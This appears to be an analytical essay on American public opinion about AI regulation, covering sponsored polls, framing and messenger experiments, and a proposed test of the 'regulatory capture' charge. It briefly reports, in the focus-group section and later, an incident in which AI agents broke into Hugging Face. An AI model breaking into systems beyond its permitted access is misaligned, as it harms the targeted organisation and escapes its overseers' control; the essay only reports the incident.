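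People can also call two goals important without choosing between them. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 69 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, while 81 per cent put safety before innovation. On a stricter measure in June, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. Another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, so a writer could report that either a minority or a large majority of Americans cares about leading, depending on whether the writer counts that group.

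### Who commissions the polls

Some of the organisations that publish these figures campaign on the issue or have money at stake. The AI Policy Institute, which also commissioned the 2023 poll in Axios, favours a cautious approach to AI. Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, commissioned a poll, covered by Common Dreams, that found only 8 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans trusted companies to prioritise safety enough. Polling from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, found more optimism, with 42 per cent of voters expecting AI to be more helpful and 39 per cent more harmful. Quinnipiac's figures were 34 per cent for more good and 53 per cent for more harm, but it asked about people's day-to-day lives.

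A poll's sponsor can get a useful number without falsifying anything, by choosing the alternatives offered and publishing the best results. Sponsored polls are most convincing when the results are inconvenient for the sponsor or when independent pollsters find something similar. A survey by Anthropic found that only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That result is inconvenient for Anthropic, and Quinnipiac's figures on trust are nearly as bad. In Anthropic's survey, 47 per cent chose holding companies legally liable for harm as a way to make AI benefit humanity, more than chose any other option.

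### Opinion and votes

A large majority in a poll may have little effect on an election. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, reports in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that 76 per cent of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The question included a reason to support regulation but none to oppose it, and no other information about the candidate. In an election, a voter who wants AI regulated may care more about prices or immigration. If both candidates support regulation, the issue gives voters no reason to choose one over the other.

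*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77 per cent of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. This does not show that they rank it above other problems, since they could call many of those urgent too.

Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51 per cent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent thought Republicans would. In September, AP-NORC let people choose neither party, and 39 per cent did, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in a statement from the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could benefit by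 persuading people it had the right approach.

Some politicians evidently thought that opposing AI would win votes, because many candidates from both parties ran against its expansion this autumn, as Claims Journal reported. The campaign group Leading the Future, however, preferred to advertise on issues other than AI, which may mean it thought AI moved few votes, or that it knew its own position was unpopular. Public First's candidate Alex Bores lost one primary, but this doesn't show how much the issue matters, since voters had other reasons to choose between the candidates. To measure that, researchers could ask people to choose between invented candidates who differ on AI, taxes and immigration.

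## What experiments show about framing and opinion on AI regulation

A poll can show that people who distrust AI companies think differently about regulation, but not that the distrust caused the difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and, according to the Sentience Institute, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust and support for restrictions. Even if there is a link, making people more suspicious of the companies might not change their views on regulation. Some may distrust the companies because they already wanted regulation and saw the companies resist it. Others may have lost work to a chatbot, which could make them both distrust the companies and want regulation.

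Surveying the same people before and after they hear a message is better, but the message may not explain all of the change in their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent afterwards. The event probably persuaded some of them. But attendees may also have guessed what answer the organisers hoped for, or taken the question more seriously the second time. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who answered twice without attending.

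### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns each participant to a group. One group reads a message, a control group reads nothing or something neutral, and everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, trust in companies and every other trait, including those the survey doesn't measure. If their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

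Suppose 1,000 people read that a licensing bill would protect large companies before saying whether they support it, and another 1,000 in a control group answer without reading this. Support is 54 per cent in the first group and 60 per cent in the control group. The message lowered support by an estimated 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true reduction is probably between 2 and 10 points. This is an average effect. Six people in every 100 could have stopped supporting the bill, or 10 could have stopped while 4 started supporting it.

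Researchers can also preregister an experiment by publishing their hypotheses before they collect the data. This makes it harder to test twenty outcomes and report only the one that showed an effect.

### Articles about AI's benefits and dangers

In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers gave Americans a one-sentence definition of AI, then had some of them read a mock news article. The favourable article (426 words) described how AI could improve health care, work, public safety and education. The unfavourable one (405 words) covered the same topics but described errors, surveillance and students who might never learn to write. The researchers compared the 829 people who read the favourable article and the 877 who read the unfavourable one with a control group of 1,330.

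The unfavourable article lowered people's expectations of AI's impact by 0.80 on a 7-point scale and their support for developing it by 0.67. It raised the importance they attached to federal regulation by only 0.21. The favourable article raised expectations by 0.40 and support for development by 0.24. The researchers had predicted that it would also reduce support for regulation, but it did not.

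Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found something similar in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans that tested only environmental messages. Some participants read that AI saves energy, others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries, and a control group read neither. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment, and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, from −100 to 100.

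The two experiments used different scales, so the table also gives each change as a share of the whole scale.

| Experiment and message | Change in beliefs about AI's impact | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| *Science Communication*, unfavourable | −0.80 (13% of the scale) | +0.21 (3.5%) |
| *Science Communication*, favourable | +0.40 (7%) | No significant change |
| Brodeur and colleagues, unfavourable | −29.4 (15%) | +5.4 (2.7%) |
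| Brodeur and colleagues, favourable | +20.5 (10%) | −4.2 (2.1%), not significant |

In both experiments, the unfavourable message changed beliefs about AI roughly four or five times as much as it changed support for regulation. This makes sense because someone's view of a law also depends on their views of government, business and taxes, which an article about AI doesn't change. The result suggests that people who want to change opinion on regulation can't rely on making AI look better or worse.

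Both results on regulation are a little less solid than they look. The *Science Communication* researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so these removals may have made the randomly assigned groups less alike. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. Their 5.4-point increase would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in an ordinary two-sided test.

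### Content, wording and a real incident

The articles in these experiments changed the information people read about AI, but much of the argument over "doomers", "rogue" agents and machines that "think" is about which words to use for the same facts. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested such wording on Americans between January and May 2026. Participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version described systems that made decisions and showed how they "think", while the other reworded the same sentences to describe patterns and mechanisms. Of the 815 participants who passed a reading test, 718 had read one of these versions, and the wording made little or no difference to their opinions.

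The other 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but there was no clear evidence that they worried more about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that reading could change opinions at all, and measured the change by comparing answers before and after. The result on safety testing is less certain because the two questionnaires asked different questions about testing, which may explain some of the change. The question about society was the same both times.

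An older experiment shows that the effect of framing can depend heavily on the particular message. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey report, gave people one of three short news articles about an AI arms race. In one, a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could cause a catastrophic war, and in the third, Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to common humanity. Only the Musk article had much effect, reducing agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. Because the Musk and Hawking articles differed in both speaker and argument, the experiment can't show why only one worked. Musk's reputation has also changed considerably since then.

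FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the largest set of tests, on 7,867 American adults. The institute, which advises campaigners on how to present social issues, ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, so some participants answered before ChatGPT was released. One message, close to the language of this dispute, was that the system is "rigged to put profits over people", that big corporations control the development of AI, and that the public should hold them accountable and regulate their use of data. Sacks uses the same suspicion of the companies to argue against regulation.

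The institute's methods supplement doesn't show whether that message raised support for regulation. The institute asked about audits, lawsuits and a new federal commission, but the effects in the supplement concern people's understanding of bias and the human role in AI. For example, agreement that biased AI does harm was 6.5 per cent higher than in the control group when a message compared AI to an echo of society's biases and also mentioned the interests of the powerful, and 1.75 per cent higher when it made the comparison without mentioning them. With more than thirty messages and several outcomes for each, a few results of that size could appear by chance.

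More recently, the research firm Engagious played scripts to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who registered their reactions on a dial (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In late July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about, and conservatives then took the danger seriously.

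This was not a randomised experiment. The August groups were different people, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Even so, the result is what one would expect if people discount testimony from executives with a stake in AI but not an event they could look up. In the July round, participants already supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared catastrophe, so the incident probably did more to raise belief in the danger than to raise support for regulation.

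### Distrusted messengers

A source cue is information about who holds a view, which people use as a shortcut in judging that view. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025) summarises research by Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa, who concluded that such cues work best when an issue is complex and people know or care little about it. AI regulation is such an issue for most voters.

The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied a similar case, California's 1988 vote on five rival ballot measures to reform car insurance, some of which the insurance industry backed. He surveyed voters as they left the polls and found that those who knew little about the measures but knew which side the industry was on voted much like those who understood the details. If voters respond to AI regulation the same way, telling them that OpenAI and Anthropic support a bill should reduce support for it among those who distrust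 the companies.

But a distrusted source can be persuasive when it seems to argue against its own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was unconvincing when he said that the courts had too much power, but quite persuasive when he said they had too little. Whether a company's endorsement helps or hurts a rule should therefore depend on whether people think the rule would hurt the company. Someone who hears only that Anthropic wants audits may take this as an admission that its products are dangerous. If they also hear the charge of regulatory capture, that Anthropic wants audits because they would hurt its rivals more, the same endorsement could make them less likely to support the audits.

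Few experiments on AI policy have varied who delivers the message. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment, within a representative American survey, that varied both the messenger and the content. The messages covered racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models. The abstract listed by the Social Science Research Council gives no results.

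Brodeur and colleagues attributed their messages either to a scientist or to a news outlet reporting scientists' findings. The choice of source affected only one of many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. This is weak evidence of how people would react to Altman or Amodei, since neither source had a commercial interest in AI.

A Verasight poll in June provided a better test of a disliked source. It asked Americans about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a random half of them that the proposal came from Bernie Sanders. Support was 69 per cent without his name and 64 per cent with it. Among Republicans it fell from 59 to 48 per cent. The poll's stated margin of error is 2.8 points, and the margin for a difference between two random halves is twice that, so the overall fall of 5 points could be chance. The fall among Republicans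 is larger, but it comes from fewer people and is therefore a less precise estimate. If the fall is real, Sanders's name reduced Republican support, but nearly half of Republicans still supported a very radical proposal from a socialist.

Warning people about a source can also make it less persuasive. In a preregistered experiment on 2,144 Americans last winter, researchers warned some participants, before a short conversation with ChatGPT, that it might be biased. The strongest warning made the chatbot 28 per cent less persuasive.

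The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* removed the names from quotations by prominent people before asking voters how compelling they were. This is a sensible way to compare arguments, but voters who find an anonymous quotation compelling may find it unconvincing once they learn that a technology executive said it.

Lundgren and Tallberg's comparison of rules developed by governments and by technology firms came closest to testing the idea of capture. People slightly preferred governments overall. They preferred governments for AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI at work. However, the proposals with firms in charge describe self-regulation, while accusations of capture are mostly about laws that Congress writes after companies have asked for them.

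### Competing messages and fading effects

In most of these experiments people read only one side, but in everyday life they hear Amodei's warning and Sacks's reply within a day of each other. In a 2007 article, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman described experiments that tested the effect of reading both sides. Participants read that a proposal to limit urban growth would preserve open space, that it would raise housing costs, or both. Each argument moved opinion when it appeared alone. When people read two strong arguments on opposite sides, the effects largely cancelled out, and average opinion ended up near that of people who had read neither.

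Opposing messages did not always cancel each other out. Other people had rated the persuasiveness of each argument beforehand, and a weak argument did little against a strong one and sometimes backfired. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people read it. Repeating the phrase "regulatory capture" should therefore achieve less than explaining how a particular audit requirement would hurt a particular kind of start-up.

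Suppose that 60 per cent of people support a bill, that a warning about rogue agents alone would raise this to 66 per cent, and that an accusation of regulatory capture alone would lower it to 55. If the effects simply add up, support among people who hear both will be about 61 per cent. Without the warning it would be 6 points lower, and without the accusation 5 points higher, but a pollster who saw almost no overall change might conclude that neither side had persuaded anyone. The small average change may also hide movement in opposite directions, for instance if Democrats respond mainly to the warning and Republicans mainly to the accusation.

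A person can accept both the warning about AI and the charge of regulatory capture, so the two accounts in this dispute are less directly opposed than the arguments about open space and housing costs. The University of Maryland's consultations suggest that hearing strong arguments against regulation doesn't undo support for it, though the arguments it reported were not about capture.

In a 2010 article, Chong and Druckman reported what happened when people received the opposing messages some time apart instead of together. Most participants were swayed by the most recent message, because the effect of the earlier one had mostly worn off. People who had formed a definite opinion while reading the first message were more likely to keep that opinion. Alan Gerber and colleagues found a similar decline outside the laboratory, when a Texas governor's campaign let them randomize where it broadcast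 its television advertisements. The advertisements had a strong effect that largely disappeared within a week or two.

Newspaper opinion pieces can have longer-lasting effects. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found that a substantial part of the effect remained a month after people read them. Participants in the AI experiments above were not surveyed again after a delay, so nobody knows whether the effect of an article about AI fades more like that of a television advertisement or that of an opinion piece.

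People can also forget the source of an argument sooner than the argument itself. In a 1951 experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, people at first found the same article much more convincing when it came from a trustworthy source than from an untrustworthy one. Four weeks later the difference had gone, apparently because they no longer connected the article with its source. Voters might similarly remember that AI agents broke into a company but forget that the warning about it came from Amodei. Attacks on his motives would then need to be repeated more often than the warning.

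Experiments may also underestimate the effect of messages that people have already heard. By late September most Americans had followed news of the proposed slowdown, and some will have seen the replies to it. If the accusation of regulatory capture has already changed their minds, reading it again in a survey will have little effect, and the control group's answers will already reflect it. This makes an experiment on AI regulation harder to interpret now than it would have been in 2023. There is also a bias toward overestimating the effect, because participants have to read messages that they could skip outside an experiment.

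### Legislators and party cues

Legislators have staff, receive lobbyists and answer to parties, so findings about the public may not apply to them. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators' offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined how three states had passed laws on AI. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

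At that time the parties agreed on a good deal. Sixty-five per cent of the legislators surveyed wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 per cent regarded its social and ethical risks as a major concern. They disagreed more about methods. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to. Only about 2 per cent of the offices that received the survey answered it, so these figures are rough at best.

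The laws themselves are better evidence of how reframing can matter. A 2019 Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial began as a measure against racial bias. When opponents disputed that such bias existed, its Republican sponsor emphasised that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement for public access, and passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race drew Republican opposition.

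A 2021 Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' software passed on a party-line vote, after insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A bill restricting facial recognition drew more Republican support the following year, after six academics testified or wrote in its favour. The academics may have helped, but the bills differed in many other ways, and case studies can't separate these influences the way random assignment can.

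Jacobson and colleagues mention regulatory capture and the size of government among the concerns that a choice of regulator can raise. This suggests that accusations of capture could affect legislators' views of a bill's details more than their views of its purpose. A Republican who accepts that AI is dangerous may still object to a new agency, and can cite capture as a reason that many Democrats respect.

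In an experiment published in 2023, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a policy organisation that emailed more than 7,000 state legislators about AI. Some legislators received a story about a person affected by AI, some received expert information, and others received a plainer message. The Schiffs then recorded who opened the links. Stories and expert information increased engagement by about the same amount, which is surprising for such a technical subject. But opening a link is weak evidence that a legislator would vote for a bill, and neither kind of email accused anyone of bad faith.

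If the parties take opposite sides on AI regulation, all arguments will probably have less influence. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested how party polarisation affects the influence of arguments in 2013 (*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, 2026, summarises the design). They presented strong and weak arguments for and against a policy with no party cues, cues that the parties were not far apart, or cues that they were polarised. When people believed the parties were polarised, they tended to follow their own party even if its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in their opinions. Without polarisation, they mostly followed the stronger argument. Neither party yet owns the issue of AI, so arguments about danger or competition can still persuade people.

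### The untested charge of regulatory capture

The most common argument against AI companies' regulatory proposals is that the companies stand to gain from them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people this, or telling them that the companies support a regulation, changes public support for it. The Hoes and Gilardi experiments tested a different accusation, that talk of extinction distracts people.

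A suitable experiment would describe one real measure, such as an annual outside audit for the largest developers, and randomly vary what else people read:

| Group | Added to the description of the audit |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Endorsement | OpenAI and Anthropic support it |
| Burden | Critics say the cost would weigh most on smaller companies |
| Capture | Both of these statements |
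| Capture with reply | Both statements, and supporters' answer that small companies are exempt |

The burden group is needed because the charge of capture combines a claim about a rule's effects with a claim about motives. Suppose the endorsement alone lowers support by 2 points and the burden alone lowers it by 4. A combined drop of 6 points would mean that suspicion of the companies' motives added nothing to the ordinary argument about costs, while a drop of 10 would mean that it added 4 points.

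Researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 65 per cent. They would need about twice as many to detect an extra 5 points from combining the two statements. They should also ask whether people would prefer a stricter rule or none, because someone who turns against an audit that OpenAI supports may want a tougher one. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect had lasted.

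Existing research suggests that the charge of protectionism would probably lower support for the particular rule, at least among people who had thought the companies were acting against their own interests. It seems less likely to turn people against all regulation, since so many Americans are already suspicious of the companies and want the government to act anyway. A single message would probably change support by a few percentage points and lose much of its effect within weeks. That would hardly matter to a proposal with 80 per cent support, but it could decide a close vote on a ballot measure, especially if opponents kept repeating the charge until polling day.

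There is less evidence about the word "doomer". The psychologist Michael Wood found in 2016 that calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" did not make people believe it less, and Hou and colleagues found that changes of wording had little effect on opinions about AI. Both results suggest that the insult has less effect than the people who use it suppose. But "doomer" describes a person, not a claim, and may work as a source cue, leading readers to think that a stranger belongs to a group they dislike. Researchers could test this by attributing an identical warning to "an AI researcher" or "an AI doomer". They would need a separate study of engineers and officials to find out whether fear of the label stops people from giving warnings.
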